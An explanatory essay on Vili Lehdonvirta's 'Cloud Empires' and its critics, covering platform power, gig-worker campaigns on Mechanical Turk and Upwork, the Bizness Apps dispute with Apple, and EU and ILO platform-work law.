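# Democratic control of digital platforms: Vili Lehdonvirta's proposals in "Cloud Empires"

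## What "Cloud Empires" says about platform power and how to check it

A digital platform is a system run by a company, where other people trade, work or publish under the company's rules. Examples include Amazon's marketplace, Apple's App Store and the freelancing site Upwork. The company sets the fees, decides which goods, apps or workers to admit, settles disputes and can expel anyone who breaks its rules. The people who earn a living there have no vote on these decisions. Proposals to change this usually rely on governments to regulate the companies or split them up. Another approach relies on the users, who might organise and win a share in making the rules, somewhat as citizens once did in states.

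Vili Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist, developed that idea in *Cloud Empires*, which MIT Press published in September 2022. He is professor of technology policy at Aalto University in Finland, and the Oxford Internet Institute lists him as a former professor.

### Platforms as suppliers of order

The pioneers of the commercial internet wanted to do without central authority, but they ended up running companies with rulebooks, taxes and something like courts. Lehdonvirta argues in *The Great Betrayal* (2023), an essay with excerpts from the book, that this happened because trade between strangers raises the same difficulties online as anywhere else. Buyers need some assurance against cheating. Employers need to know that workers really did the job, workers need to know that they will be paid, and the two have to find each other without too much effort or expense. Social scientists call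 the arrangements that settle such matters institutions, meaning formal or informal rules that effectively structure how people deal with one another. A law that has no effect is no longer an institution, as Lehdonvirta put it in an interview with Rafael Grohmann, *Platform Economy in an Institutional Approach* (2022).

Online marketplaces first relied on informal rules. Usenet, a network of discussion groups dating from the 1980s, hosted an early marketplace where traders kept their word because cheating would lose them the goodwill of a small community. In the 1990s, commercial providers brought millions of newcomers online, and scammers and spammers took over the marketplace, as Lehdonvirta recounted on the Rational Reminder podcast episode *Understanding Crypto 15*. eBay began by having buyers and sellers rate each other, then added a detailed code of rules when ratings failed to stop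 fraud, according to Jukka Rintamäki's Finnish review of the book, *Alustayhtiöitä kesyttämässä* (2024). Even the libertarian founder of Silk Road, an online drugs market, found that he could not run a sizeable market without coercion.

Lehdonvirta writes on page 7 that platforms are "powerful precisely because in certain important ways they emulate the state". Timur Ergen (2024) quotes this sentence in *On Vili Lehdonvirta's Cloud Empires*, at the opening of a symposium of five critics.

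In his research, Lehdonvirta met a Filipino freelancer whose client in London refused to pay. Suing in London might not have been legally possible, and would have cost far too much if it was. But the freelancer could complain to the platform where the two had made their deal. In such disputes, the platform company acts as a kind of judge and applies its own rules, not British or Philippine law. It also vouches for the parties' identities, which states do not do very well across borders.

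eBay handles roughly 60 million disputes a year. Rintamäki sets this beside about 4 million in the British courts and 90 million in the American ones. An eBay dispute is presumably a smaller matter than most lawsuits, so the comparison shows the volume of the work better than its weight. Rintamäki draws a different lesson from it anyway: no binding law, let alone a constitution, stands behind eBay's decisions, and in the last resort they are arbitrary.

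Unlike a state's rules, which apply within a territory, a platform's rules apply to its users wherever they are. Lehdonvirta's research group found that more than 90 per cent of Upwork contracts are between an employer and a worker in different countries. He considers this reach an achievement, since it lets small traders from Lagos or Ho Chi Minh City do business almost as if borders did not exist. But he thinks it also revives an old problem: "authorities protect us, but who will protect us from the authorities?" Once Amazon became dominant, he writes, it raised its fees, bent the rules in favour of insiders and took over successful listings from independent sellers. He compares how platforms are governed to Stuart England, with formal rules and courts of a sort, but a sovereign who can override both.

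Ergen, a sociologist at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, admires this account but warns that people who explain an institution by the problem it solves tend to assume that it solves the problem well. A ride-hailing app can coordinate drivers and passengers and also extract money from taxi systems and labour markets. Lehdonvirta agreed in his reply. He argued that the problems of exchange limit what kinds of order can work, which is why the founders' more radical schemes failed. Within those limits, though, rulers can sacrifice some efficiency to divert more of the proceeds to a favoured group, and other groups can push back. His remedy depends on that concession, because users would have nothing to vote on if efficiency dictated every rule.

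Niamh Healy's review, *Cloud empires*, objects that Lehdonvirta only briefly acknowledges that the US government deliberately kept public-utility regulation away from internet services in the 1990s, through measures such as the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Markets may well need somebody to keep order, but private companies came to do it with so little supervision partly because the government chose to let them.

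### Why users cannot simply leave

People can discipline a ruler or a company by leaving, which social scientists call exit, or by taking part in its decisions, which they call voice. Competition policy relies on exit. The reasoning is that if there were two large platforms instead of one, dissatisfied users would switch, and the fear of losing them would restrain both owners.

Lehdonvirta explained to Grohmann why he doubts this. Two people who make a contract have to accept the same contract law, because otherwise nobody could tell who was right in a dispute. A platform is a similar set of rules, so anyone who wants to do business with the people on it has to join it too. This need for common rules accounts for a good part of a marketplace's network effect, the rise in its value to each user as more people use it. A seller or freelancer who leaves alone therefore leaves nearly everything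 behind, including contacts, reputation, name recognition and knowledge of how things work there. Lehdonvirta told Rational Reminder that every user could hate the rules and the platform could still win, because each of them would face that loss separately.

Users would have to leave together, which is a collective action problem: all would gain if all acted, but each has reason to leave the effort to others. Nobody wants to be the first to give up a good rating and move to an empty marketplace. Lehdonvirta concludes that users need political institutions, meaning procedures by which a group makes binding decisions, including who sets the rules. Users could then tell the owners to change a rule or face a strike or a mass departure. On this argument, users need a voice before exit can become a believable threat again.

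The reasoning is weaker where people can use two platforms at once. A merchant who lists the same goods on eBay and Amazon can gradually shift business from one to the other without waiting for anyone else. Lawmakers could also make leaving easier. Rintamäki mentions a proposal by the journalist Cory Doctorow to let users carry their profiles to a rival service, so that an Upwork freelancer would keep years of ratings. This would remove part of the penalty for leaving, but good ratings are of little use on a site without clients.

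The difficulty of leaving is also important in Lehdonvirta's exchange with Suvina Singal of Brown University, who asked in the symposium what sets a platform apart from any other large firm. Ordinary companies also have customer-service departments and private procedures for settling disputes, and American corporations have used such procedures widely since the late 1990s. Singal suggested that the main difference may be that online companies have found ways around the regulation that binds other firms.

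Lehdonvirta gave two reasons for likening platforms to states rather than ordinary companies. First, platforms are open infrastructures that the public can use for whatever exchanges they like, as they can use the laws and courts of a market-liberal state, whereas a private company directs its employees towards its own ends. Second, an employee who dislikes the rules can, with some difficulty, find another employer, but an app developer who dislikes Apple's rules "has no such option". Some earlier companies, such as the East India Company in eighteenth-century South Asia, were just as hard to escape, and he is willing to call them de facto states too.

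Both answers have weaknesses. Lehdonvirta himself says that platforms have drifted towards serving their insiders, as private companies or autocratic states do, so the worst offenders are also the ones that least resemble open infrastructure. Platforms also vary in how hard they are to leave, and the App Store is much harder to leave than a small marketplace with a dozen rivals. His argument therefore holds only for platforms above a certain size, which may be enough for his purposes.

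### The remedies he doubts

Lehdonvirta says in *The Great Betrayal* that he does not oppose government intervention, but he expects it to fall short of what people want from it.

Lehdonvirta writes on page 220 that splitting a platform into several smaller copies would "reduce its market power but also reduce its value to people", because people come to a platform for the number of others they can reach under one set of rules. Melike Arslan, another of the symposium's critics, does not see why the choice should be between one ruler and no common rules. In some competitive markets, private bodies such as standard-setting organisations and certification institutes write rules that rival firms share. The rules are voluntary, but network effects enforce them, and they often reflect a wider range of interests than one company's terms of service. Antitrust authorities, who police monopolies and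 cartels, could push platforms into such arrangements by taking away their power to dictate terms alone.

Lehdonvirta replied that this had already been tried in the Usenet marketplace, where competing service providers used open standards and nobody had overall authority. Some standards need little policing because firms gain nothing by departing from them, but fraud and spam do need policing. Each provider saved itself trouble by leaving the clean-up to the others, and the market collapsed. He added that when private firms do maintain common rules successfully, a state can usually enforce their agreements, and no such authority exists in the transnational space where platforms operate.

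Usenet is good evidence against common standards that nobody enforces, but weaker evidence against Arslan's proposal, which includes a regulator. Lehdonvirta partly concedes this. He says states could help to underpin a common framework, but the effort would "unavoidably become entangled in geopolitics".

Arslan also argues that competition might help users to organise. Before their revolutions, the monarchies of France, Russia and China faced growing military competition from abroad, which forced them to reform. Platform owners facing competition might likewise listen to their merchants sooner. Current antitrust law also makes it harder for users to organise. If all Uber drivers agreed on a minimum fare and demanded it from the company, they could face an antitrust suit, yet the same law is lenient towards a platform that dictates prices to everyone who works on it. Arslan would change the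 law to permit the drivers' agreement. Lehdonvirta's reply addresses neither point, which is a pity, since both are compatible with his own programme and the legal change would remove an obstacle to it.

A narrower measure would forbid companies like Amazon to sell on the marketplaces they run. Lehdonvirta accepts that a ban could stop some abuses, but it would do nothing about exorbitant fees or insecure work. He insists that "the root problem remains" (p. 223): the same technologists and venture capitalists would still rule the marketplace, and their interests diverge from those of its users after a certain point.

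Blockchains appeal to people who trust neither companies nor states. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly so that, in principle, no single administrator can alter it. The cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum each run on one. Supporters hoped blockchains would enforce contracts and protect property without giving anyone power to abuse. In the Rational Reminder interview, Lehdonvirta compared Bitcoin's design to the kleroterion, a stone device the ancient Athenians used each morning to draw lots for public office. Bitcoin's software runs a similar lottery about every ten minutes to decide who records the latest transactions. But Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, included no equivalent of the assemblies that made Athens's laws.

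The DAO was an investment fund that ran entirely on Ethereum code and was not registered under any country's company law. It raised about $150 million. Somebody found a flaw in the code and siphoned off around a third of the money. Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote that the withdrawals were legitimate because the fund's own terms made the code the final authority. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin stepped in, and the developers altered the system to return the money to the investors. Certain people could therefore stop code that Ethereum's website had advertised as "unstoppable", and no agreed procedure governed when they could do so. Lehdonvirta calls this condition cryptocracy, or hidden rule.

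Dissatisfied users can copy the software and start a rival version, as some did after the DAO affair, but anyone who leaves alone has nobody to trade with. Lehdonvirta also describes what he calls the governance paradox. If users could agree on a fair way to make the rules and hold the administrators to them, they could run the whole system on an ordinary server, and it is unclear why they would still need the blockchain.

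Finally, nationalisation would make a platform answerable to a state and, if the state is a democracy, to its citizens, but most of the platform's users may be citizens of other countries. In Rintamäki's account of the argument, most large platform companies are based in the United States and only 15 per cent of the world's platform companies are based in Europe, so European users' data would mostly go to the American federal government. Lehdonvirta's general principle is that "no territorial government can legitimately represent the interests of the users" of a platform without territory. For the same reason, he is uneasy when European Union rules bind traders in Africa and Southeast Asia, even though he considers the EU the most democratic of the powerful regulators.

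Healy thinks Lehdonvirta rules out public-utility regulation too quickly, and the argument from borders does seem weaker against regulation than against ownership, because a government can cap the fees its own residents pay without representing all of a platform's users.

### The proposal and the four classes

Lehdonvirta reasons that if no single nation is the right public for a platform, the right public is its users, wherever they live. His policy, which Arslan quotes from page 233, begins with "helping platforms' different social classes to organize for their own benefit". Those classes should then be encouraged to defend their interests jointly against the "platform aristocrats", and protected from retaliation if they do. The wording does not specify who should help and protect them. Rintamäki reads it as a job for large economic areas such as the European Union, whose laws could support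 users against owners.

According to James Muldoon, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 2022, Lehdonvirta also wants "political institutions for collective decision-making" on platforms, which might grow out of users' existing forums and social media groups. Muldoon also describes Lehdonvirta's call for a digital charter of fundamental rights that would limit the owners' power. The table of contents of *Cloud Empires* lists a section called "Writing a Digital Constitution" in the concluding chapter.

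The classes take their names from feudal Europe. The aristocrats own and run the platforms. Lehdonvirta's "digital middle class", whom he also calls burghers, ranks below them and consists of prosperous platform users who are not owners. Muldoon quotes a list from page 231 that includes app developers, online merchants, freelance specialists, streamers and influencers. The peasants are low-paid workers who label data, moderate posts or fill in surveys. Rintamäki places the "cattle" at the bottom. These are ordinary internet users, who seldom demand anything from the people in power.

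Lehdonvirta places his hopes in the middle class because its members have money, connections and less to fear. He bases this on campaigns he studied, in which low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and better-paid freelancers on Upwork failed to move the companies, while app developers forced Apple to retreat. But his class boundaries are a little loose. He counts freelance specialists as burghers on page 231, but in the interview with Grohmann he placed the Upwork protesters lower, in an upper working class or lower middle class. To predict a campaign's success from class position, he would need to classify such groups before knowing the outcome. Rintamäki raises the more practical worry that some platforms, such as Mechanical Turk, have peasants and no burghers, so it is hard to see who would take up the workers' cause there.

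Lehdonvirta cites Virginia as a precedent for a company turning into a democracy. It began in 1606 as the Virginia Company of London, a venture with shareholders, a board of directors and a plan to attract artisans and tradesmen to a new town and tax them. The settlers demanded a say in how the company ran the place, and Virginia is now a democratic state, though Lehdonvirta admits that this took a couple of hundred years.

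### The missing route

Singal finds the path to user control "not entirely clear". *Book review* (2026), a blog post of 12 April, makes the same complaint more strongly. The reviewer thought the book examined the problem carefully but offered only a few "almost cursory" observations about how a bourgeois revolution might go, and wanted a "road map" that started from existing efforts. Readers of advance copies had noticed the same weakness in 2022, and one wrote in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* that the proposals amount to brief notes in the conclusion. Lehdonvirta's reply to the symposium does not supply the missing detail.

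The route may be harder than Lehdonvirta allows because of timing. *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*, a political science article, argues that users have the most influence early in a platform's life, when a revolt could still make it fail. As the network grows, collective action becomes more difficult and threats to leave become less credible. If so, users of the giant platforms Lehdonvirta writes about would be organising at the least favourable time.

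If they managed it, somebody would have to decide who votes and on what. Buyers and sellers are both subject to a marketplace's rules but want different things from them. One vote per account could give control to ordinary users, the group Lehdonvirta expects least from, while votes in proportion to sales would give it to the biggest merchants. Fees and expulsions are obvious matters to vote on, but the order of search results can determine just as surely whether a seller succeeds or fails.

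*Countervailing Platform Power* (2026), a law review article, proposes more institutional mechanisms than Lehdonvirta does. Under its "compact", communities of users become the primary decision-makers and the platform keeps only enumerated powers. It also includes collective bargaining between users and the platform, and a collective right for users to take their data elsewhere. Lehdonvirta does not settle what happens when users vote for a lower commission and the shareholders refuse.

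## Gig workers: the Mechanical Turk and Upwork campaigns

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs that people did better than computers. Companies and researchers, called requesters, post tasks such as transcribing audio, digitising receipts or sorting data to train machine-learning systems. Workers compete for the tasks and earn a fee for each, sometimes a penny. Amazon's terms make them independent contractors, so American workers have no right to a minimum wage. In *Turkopticon*, a history of a workers' project she co-founded, Irani (2025) explains that a requester can also reject finished work, keep it and pay nothing. Each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, and a low rating shuts the worker out of most other tasks.

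Kristy Milland, a Mechanical Turk worker in Toronto, was the lead administrator of Turker Nation, an online forum for workers on the site. She used the forum to organise a collective appeal to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. She wanted him to listen to the workers and give them a say in the site's rules. Lehdonvirta told Grohmann that few workers joined, and that similar attempts had fared no better.

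He attributes this to fear and overwork rather than lack of interest. Pay was low and problems were constant, but workers feared losing their accounts, and Amazon had thrown people off the site for breaking its terms. Many also worked such long hours that they had no time for politics. Milland's own history fits this explanation. While her husband was out of work, she supported the family on her Mechanical Turk income and worked so hard that she developed a repetitive strain injury. She began to campaign only after he found a job and she no longer needed the site.

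The workers also had trouble finding one another. Lehdonvirta said that two of them could be neighbours and pass in the street without knowing they did the same job. A forum solves only part of this problem. *Can virtual workers strike?* (Lehdonvirta, 2015), which draws on interviews with workers, points out that a trade union usually gathers people with a particular skill or employer, which gives it some control over the supply of their labour. An online forum gathers whoever happens to find it through a search engine or a friend. On CrowdFlower, a similar site, some of the people doing tasks were shoppers earning discount tokens or gamers collecting virtual currency, and they may not have thought of themselves as workers.

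Forums could even discourage organising. Irani and several colleagues, including Milland, found that some workers were afraid to raise the subject because others disagreed fiercely about what a worker could legitimately expect. Workers called these rows "mega-drama".

### Turkopticon and the mass rejections

Irani and Six Silberman started Turkopticon in 2009 as a browser extension that let workers review requesters and warn each other about the bad ones. At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used it to write reviews. But after ten years Amazon had done nothing about the practices the reviews described, and Irani concluded that the company was leaving volunteers to repair its marketplace. In 2019 she found a grant, and a committee of workers began turning the project into a campaigning organisation.

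The committee surveyed workers in 2020 and chose to campaign against mass rejections, an issue on which the great majority agreed. In a mass rejection, a requester collects a large batch of finished work and then refuses to pay for it. The organisers' petition asked Amazon to cap the number of rejections that could count against a worker's rating, for example at ten a day, and to consult the workers' forums about further solutions. The organisers accepted that some work was bad, so they did not ask Amazon to abolish rejections. A few thousand people signed the petition.

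Amazon's staff corresponded and met with the organisers over three years, but committed to nothing. In 2022 a requester, AI Insights, rejected the work on all 70,000 of its tasks, which paid a penny each. Amazon admitted six months later that the rejections were wrong, but refused to compensate the workers. The unpaid wages came to only about $700, so the damage to workers' ratings was probably the greater loss. Amazon could have repaired the ratings without paying anybody.

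The organisers have had smaller successes. They set up a system for reinstating workers whose accounts Amazon had suspended by mistake, and they began sending Amazon's staff a weekly report on bad requesters. This lets them communicate with the company but gives them no say in its rules. In 2024 they extended their work to data workers on all platforms, because Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people label data for AI.

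### Upwork's new fees

Upwork's freelancers include software developers and graphic designers. The company had long taken a flat 10 per cent of what they billed. It then introduced a scale that ran from 20 per cent on small contracts down to 5 per cent on the largest.

A freelancer who did a $100 job for each of five small clients would have paid Upwork $50 under the flat fee and $100 under the new scale. A freelancer who billed $500 to a single client, on a contract that already qualified for the lowest rate, would have paid $50 under the flat fee and $25 under the new scale. Upwork's income from the two would have risen from $100 to $125, with the first freelancer's extra $50 covering both the $25 increase and the second freelancer's $25 discount.

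Lehdonvirta told Grohmann that several thousand workers joined the protest. Nearer the time, Wood (2017) reported in *Variable geographies of protest among online gig workers* that 898 workers had complained on the platform's own forum and 547 had signed an online petition. Wood does not name the platform, but Lehdonvirta describes the Upwork protest as one he and Wood studied, and the doubled fees match. Wood puts the total at over a thousand, and it cannot have exceeded 1,445 even if nobody did both, so Lehdonvirta's figure looks like an exaggeration. Upwork kept the new fee scale despite the protest.

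*Antagonism beyond employment* (Wood and Lehdonvirta, 2021) examines why freelancers, who run their own businesses, protested instead of taking their custom elsewhere. It draws on 70 interviews and observation of gig workers' events, with fieldwork in North America, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. Wood and Lehdonvirta found that freelancers walked away from bad clients but could not do the same to the platform. A copywriter in Los Angeles spoke of "firing" her clients. The iLabour Project's *Why do platform workers protest?* quotes a digital marketer in the same city who said that most people he knew disliked the main platform, which had bought two others. He had tried a rival, found it worse and come back.

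Wood and Lehdonvirta call this position "subordinated agency". The platform gives freelancers more freedom in dealing with clients but makes them dependent on the platform itself. This leads to recurring conflict over fees, competition and the lack of a voice, and makes freelancers want representation even though they still think of themselves as entrepreneurs. Their evidence supports Lehdonvirta's argument that exit is a weak check on platforms, at least where the alternatives are poor.

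### Who joins a protest

Lehdonvirta begins his explanation of the two campaigns with the economist Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action*. If a protest against a fee succeeds, every worker pays less, including those who took no part. If it fails, only the protesters lose out, and they may have lost time or had their accounts closed. A selfish worker therefore free-rides on other people's efforts, and in a large group this may mean that nobody protests.

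Factory workers could physically keep strike-breakers out with a picket line, but online workers cannot picket a website or see who is working through a strike. Couriers are better placed because they meet in person. In *Dynamics of Contention in the Gig Economy*, Wood, Martindale and Lehdonvirta cite research on food couriers in Britain and Italy who helped each other while waiting for orders and later went on strike.

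Olson's theory is too pessimistic to account for the Upwork protest, so Lehdonvirta adds three factors. People need resources, meaning enough money and security to take the risk. They may also act out of solidarity with others who are worse off, or out of outrage when somebody breaks a norm they relied on. Upwork's flat fee had lasted long enough to become such a norm, and the change hit workers with the smallest contracts hardest. One protester in London said the increase did not affect them personally, but they were angry that the company was attacking the least well-off. On this account, Milland felt solidarity with other workers throughout but acted on it only when she had the resources.

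The theory fits these two stories well, as one would expect, since Lehdonvirta developed it partly from them. Other evidence fits it less well. He told Grohmann that the Upwork protesters came mostly from the global North, where freelancers are more secure. In Wood's count, Americans were the most active group on the forum, but Filipinos were the most active on the petition, although an American had created it. Few Europeans signed it. Of the seven cities that Wood singles out as centres of protest, four are in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Philippines. Freelancers in poorer countries clearly took part, but these figures are not adjusted for the number of freelancers in each place, so better-off freelancers may still have been more likely to join.

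Turkopticon is harder to explain. Sherry Stanley, the first Mechanical Turk worker to become its lead organiser, started working on the platform in rural West Virginia because she had no transport and no other way to pay her bills. Someone in her position would be expected to be among the last to organise. The Mechanical Turk petition against mass rejections also drew more signatures than the Upwork petition, though some came from allies rather than workers and the campaign lasted much longer.

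Part of the answer is that the organisers got their resources from outside. They had Irani's grant, and they asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations, explaining that for gig workers "time organizing is time off the job". Sympathetic software engineers maintained the website. Resources seem to matter, but they don't have to come from people on the same platform. This partly answers Rintamäki's worry that Mechanical Turk has no middle class to take up the workers' cause.

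Wood, Martindale and Lehdonvirta point out that most research on gig workers' protests starts from protests that happened, and so cannot explain why most workers never protest. They therefore surveyed 430 freelancers on Upwork and PeoplePerHour, a similar site, in Finland, Germany, Italy, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom. One in five of the people they approached completed the questionnaire, and they may have been unusually willing to answer surveys.

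The researchers measured workers' anger about their conditions, how often they communicated with other workers, and how much they depended on the platform. Anger roughly corresponds to Lehdonvirta's outrage and communication to his solidarity, while dependence is close to the opposite of resources. All three were associated with greater support for collective organisation, after adjustment for age, sex, education, country and experience. An increase of one standard deviation in communication was associated with an increase of about 0.21 standard deviations in support, compared with about 0.17 for anger and 0.13 for dependence. The whole model explained only 17 per cent of the variation in support.

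The most dependent workers, those with the least freedom to leave, were somewhat more in favour of organising, although the resources factor might suggest the opposite. An earlier survey of African and Asian freelancers points the same way, with 71 per cent wanting to work together to raise pay and 25 per cent interested in organising a union. The European figures were 59 and 9 per cent.

But workers risk nothing by agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire. Those with a lot to lose may want a union most and still be afraid to start one. Half of the European freelancers said they would join a union or association if there was one, more than five times as many as wanted to organise it. This is close to what Olson would have predicted, and it suggests that many online workers would support a union but too few would organise one.

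The three factors also explain turnout better than they explain success. Lehdonvirta says the Upwork freelancers had enough resources to protest but not enough to win. I think a simpler explanation is that forum posts and signatures don't withhold any work from the company.

To make a believable threat, the freelancers would have had to stop work or leave together, and Wood's count suggests they were far from doing so. The Americans on the forum and the Filipinos on the petition seem to have belonged to separate social networks with few links between them.

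### Mutual funds

Workers might be more willing to take risks if they had something to fall back on. In *Cloud Empires*, Lehdonvirta imagines Bezos creating a safety net for platform workers from above, much as Chancellor Otto von Bismarck did for German workers in the nineteenth century. Lorenza Antonucci, who took part in the symposium with Ergen, cites historians who say instead that German workers had already created mutual funds, or *Kassen*, and that Bismarck gave these official standing, partly to keep the unions out of communist hands. Platform unions could likewise set up funds to support members when tasks or income run out. Antonucci asks what political interest Bezos would have in acting as Bismarck did.

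A fund would also weaken the free-rider problem, because it could limit payments to members, which would give even selfish workers a reason to join. But a platform can cut everyone's income at once, by raising fees or losing clients, and then all the members would need help at the same time. Turkopticon's reliance on donations suggests that the lowest-paid workers would struggle to finance such a fund on their own.

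### What the law allows

Freelancers who organise, unlike employees, can fall foul of competition law, which treats self-employed people as businesses and agreements between them on prices as cartels. Arslan gave the example of a minimum fare for Uber drivers. Irani describes the same danger for Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who could be accused of price-fixing if they negotiated a single contract. They could try to prove that they are employees, but this is harder for them than for Uber drivers because they work for many requesters through Amazon's site.

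The European Union has tried to remove the obstacle in two ways. Guidelines that the European Commission adopted in 2022 allow self-employed people without staff, including those who work through digital labour platforms, to make collective agreements on working conditions without breaking EU competition law. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes it easier to claim employee status. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* (2026) explains that the law presumes an employment relationship when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

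The directive also covers automated management, the use of software to assign work and make decisions about workers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers gain the right to be informed about these systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, which would help neighbours who never discover that they are colleagues.

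Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had not published a draft by late September. Stawiska (2026) writes in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws.

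Even full compliance with the European directive might do little for the workers in these two campaigns. Its presumption of employment suits couriers and drivers, whose work an app directs closely, better than freelancers who choose their own clients. The directive also offers little to someone working from Manila or West Virginia.

A global agreement could reach further. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The convention covers online tasks such as data labelling as well as deliveries and taxi rides, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It gives workers a right to request a written explanation and a review when an automated decision suspends their account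 or denies them pay. It also requires protection against discriminatory or otherwise unlawful suspensions. These provisions may matter most for Lehdonvirta's programme, since fear of losing their accounts kept Mechanical Turk workers from protesting.

Article 3 of the ILO's 2026 platform economy convention requires governments to promote freedom of association and recognise the right to collective bargaining. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, reads this as applying to the self-employed as well as employees. He advised the workers' side in the negotiations, but Human Rights Watch reads the article the same way. The article does not mention competition law, so a country that ratifies the convention will have to reconcile its ban on cartels with freelancers' right to bargain.

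The negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) notes. The United States, home to Amazon and Upwork, voted against it.

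## App developers and sellers: the campaign against Apple and European platform law

Lehdonvirta's main example of a campaign that worked began with a company that made cheap apps. Around 2010, a custom iPhone app cost a small business tens of thousands of dollars. Andrew Gazdecki, a college student who ran a small freelancing website, noticed that many of its visitors wanted someone to build one. He sold the site for $50,000 and put the money into a template that any restaurant or gym could use to make its own app. His company, Bizness Apps, reached more than $7 million in revenue within four years, according to Business Brokerage Press' *Built to Sell Radio*, a summary of an interview with him. A buyer then offered $15 million for 70 per cent of the company, but Gazdecki turned it down because he thought he could get more.

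Soon afterwards, on 8 June 2017, Apple banned his product by adding clause 4.2.6 to the App Store's guidelines: "Apps created from a commercialized template or app generation service will be rejected." Apple wanted to remove spam and copycat apps, which developers often made from templates, but the clause also covered apps for churches, schools and pizzerias. Gazdecki said that from 1 January 2018 the store would refuse anything his company submitted, as techpartner.news' *Apple moves to ban apps made with commercial templating tools* reported at the time.

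He had no other way to offer apps to iPhone owners, who could get them only from Apple's store. Bizness Apps' petition, *Apple: Please Allow Small Businesses to Publish Apps In The App Store*, mentioned one possible alternative, a kind of website that behaves like an app and needs no store. But this also depended on Apple, which had not built the necessary technology into the iPhone's browser.

### How Apple came to retreat

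Lehdonvirta told Grohmann that Gazdecki contacted other companies in the same position. They started the petition, called journalists they knew and pooled their money to hire a lobbyist in Washington. Thousands of app developers joined in, and eventually Apple "had to say, ok, you win".

Reports from the time describe a similar campaign but give Gazdecki less of the credit. On 10 December 2017, Gazdecki wrote in *Help us continue to fight for small businesses!* that he had nearly 1,000 signatures and was still looking for companies to form an alliance with. By then Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had written to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to complain that Apple "may be casting too wide of a net". ChowNow, which made ordering apps for 9,000 restaurants, was behind that letter and had stepped up its lobbying earlier in the year, according to WARC. It had also been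 talking to Apple for months. The Daily Herald's *Apple revises policy that could have killed apps from small businesses* credits ChowNow with leading the campaign and does not mention Gazdecki. According to Business Brokerage Press, an unsolicited email to Cook saved Gazdecki.

These accounts may all be partly right, but the order of events suggests that lobbying and the letter from Congress influenced Apple more than the petition did. The petition closed with 3,251 supporters. Gazdecki had asked people to pass it on to friends, relatives and small business owners, so fewer developers probably took part than Lehdonvirta implies.

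Apple changed the rule on 20 December, adding "unless they are submitted directly by the provider of the app's content" to the original sentence, as MacRumors (2017) reported. A pizzeria could still use a template, but it had to submit the app under its own name rather than through the template company. Alternatively, the template company could publish a single app in which customers picked a restaurant from a list. Apple also promised to waive its $99 developer fee for American government bodies and nonprofits, but not for businesses such as pizzerias.

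Gazdecki had proposed a different compromise, in which template apps would stay in the store but disappear from its category listings, since customers usually found them by searching for the business's name or scanning a code. Apple did not adopt this, but ChowNow's chief executive, Christopher Webb, was pleased with the outcome and said "our ask was never to ask them to let these changes go".

Other developers had wanted Apple to keep the rule. Danny Gorog, co-founder of an Australian firm that built apps for banks and retailers, told trade reporters that template apps clogged the store and made good ones less valuable. He may have been right about their quality, but his firm also sold the expensive alternative. If Apple had put the rule to a vote of developers, Gorog and Gazdecki would have been on opposite sides, and it is unclear who would have won.

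The episode frightened Gazdecki, and he sold the company for well over $20 million rather than wait to see what Apple would do next. Bizness Apps (2018) announced on 30 May 2018 that an investment firm called Think3 had completed the purchase. Gazdecki's resources had helped him to fight, and they also gave him a way to leave that no Mechanical Turk worker has.

Lehdonvirta infers that users with enough money and connections can change a platform's rules, but he told Grohmann that this was "only a single case". In *The Great Betrayal*, he goes further, writing that users have begun to demand political rights and "in some cases even win them". Gazdecki's campaign is poor evidence for that claim, because he asked only for "a constructive dialogue" and Apple kept its power to make rules on its own.

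Money may not fully explain the success either. Those who stood to lose their apps included churches and family restaurants in every congressional district, so politicians had good reason to take their side. Freelancers in Manila who object to Upwork's fees have no comparable political support in Washington.

### The cut in Apple's commission

Lehdonvirta's other example is a cut in fees that Apple announced in November 2020. Developers who earned less than $1 million a year would pay a commission of 15 per cent instead of 30. An Apple representative quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Lobbying Against Arizona Bill That Would Let Developers Use Third-Party Payment* (2021) said that 83 per cent of developers paid nothing because their apps were free. Most of the rest qualified for the lower rate.

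Lehdonvirta says that developers protesting against Apple and Google more or less forced Apple to make this cut. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had sued Apple in August 2020, and had then formed a lobbying group, the Coalition for App Fairness, with Spotify and others. When the case came to trial in 2021, Cook attributed the cut to the pandemic's effect on small businesses, but acknowledged that the lawsuits had been at the back of his mind.

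Epic and Spotify, the leaders of the revolt, earned far more than $1 million, so they gained nothing from Apple's concession and still paid 30 per cent. The concession went to the developers whose fees Apple could most easily do without. It benefited a great many small firms, and it was also a sensible way to divide the opposition, whether or not Apple intended that.

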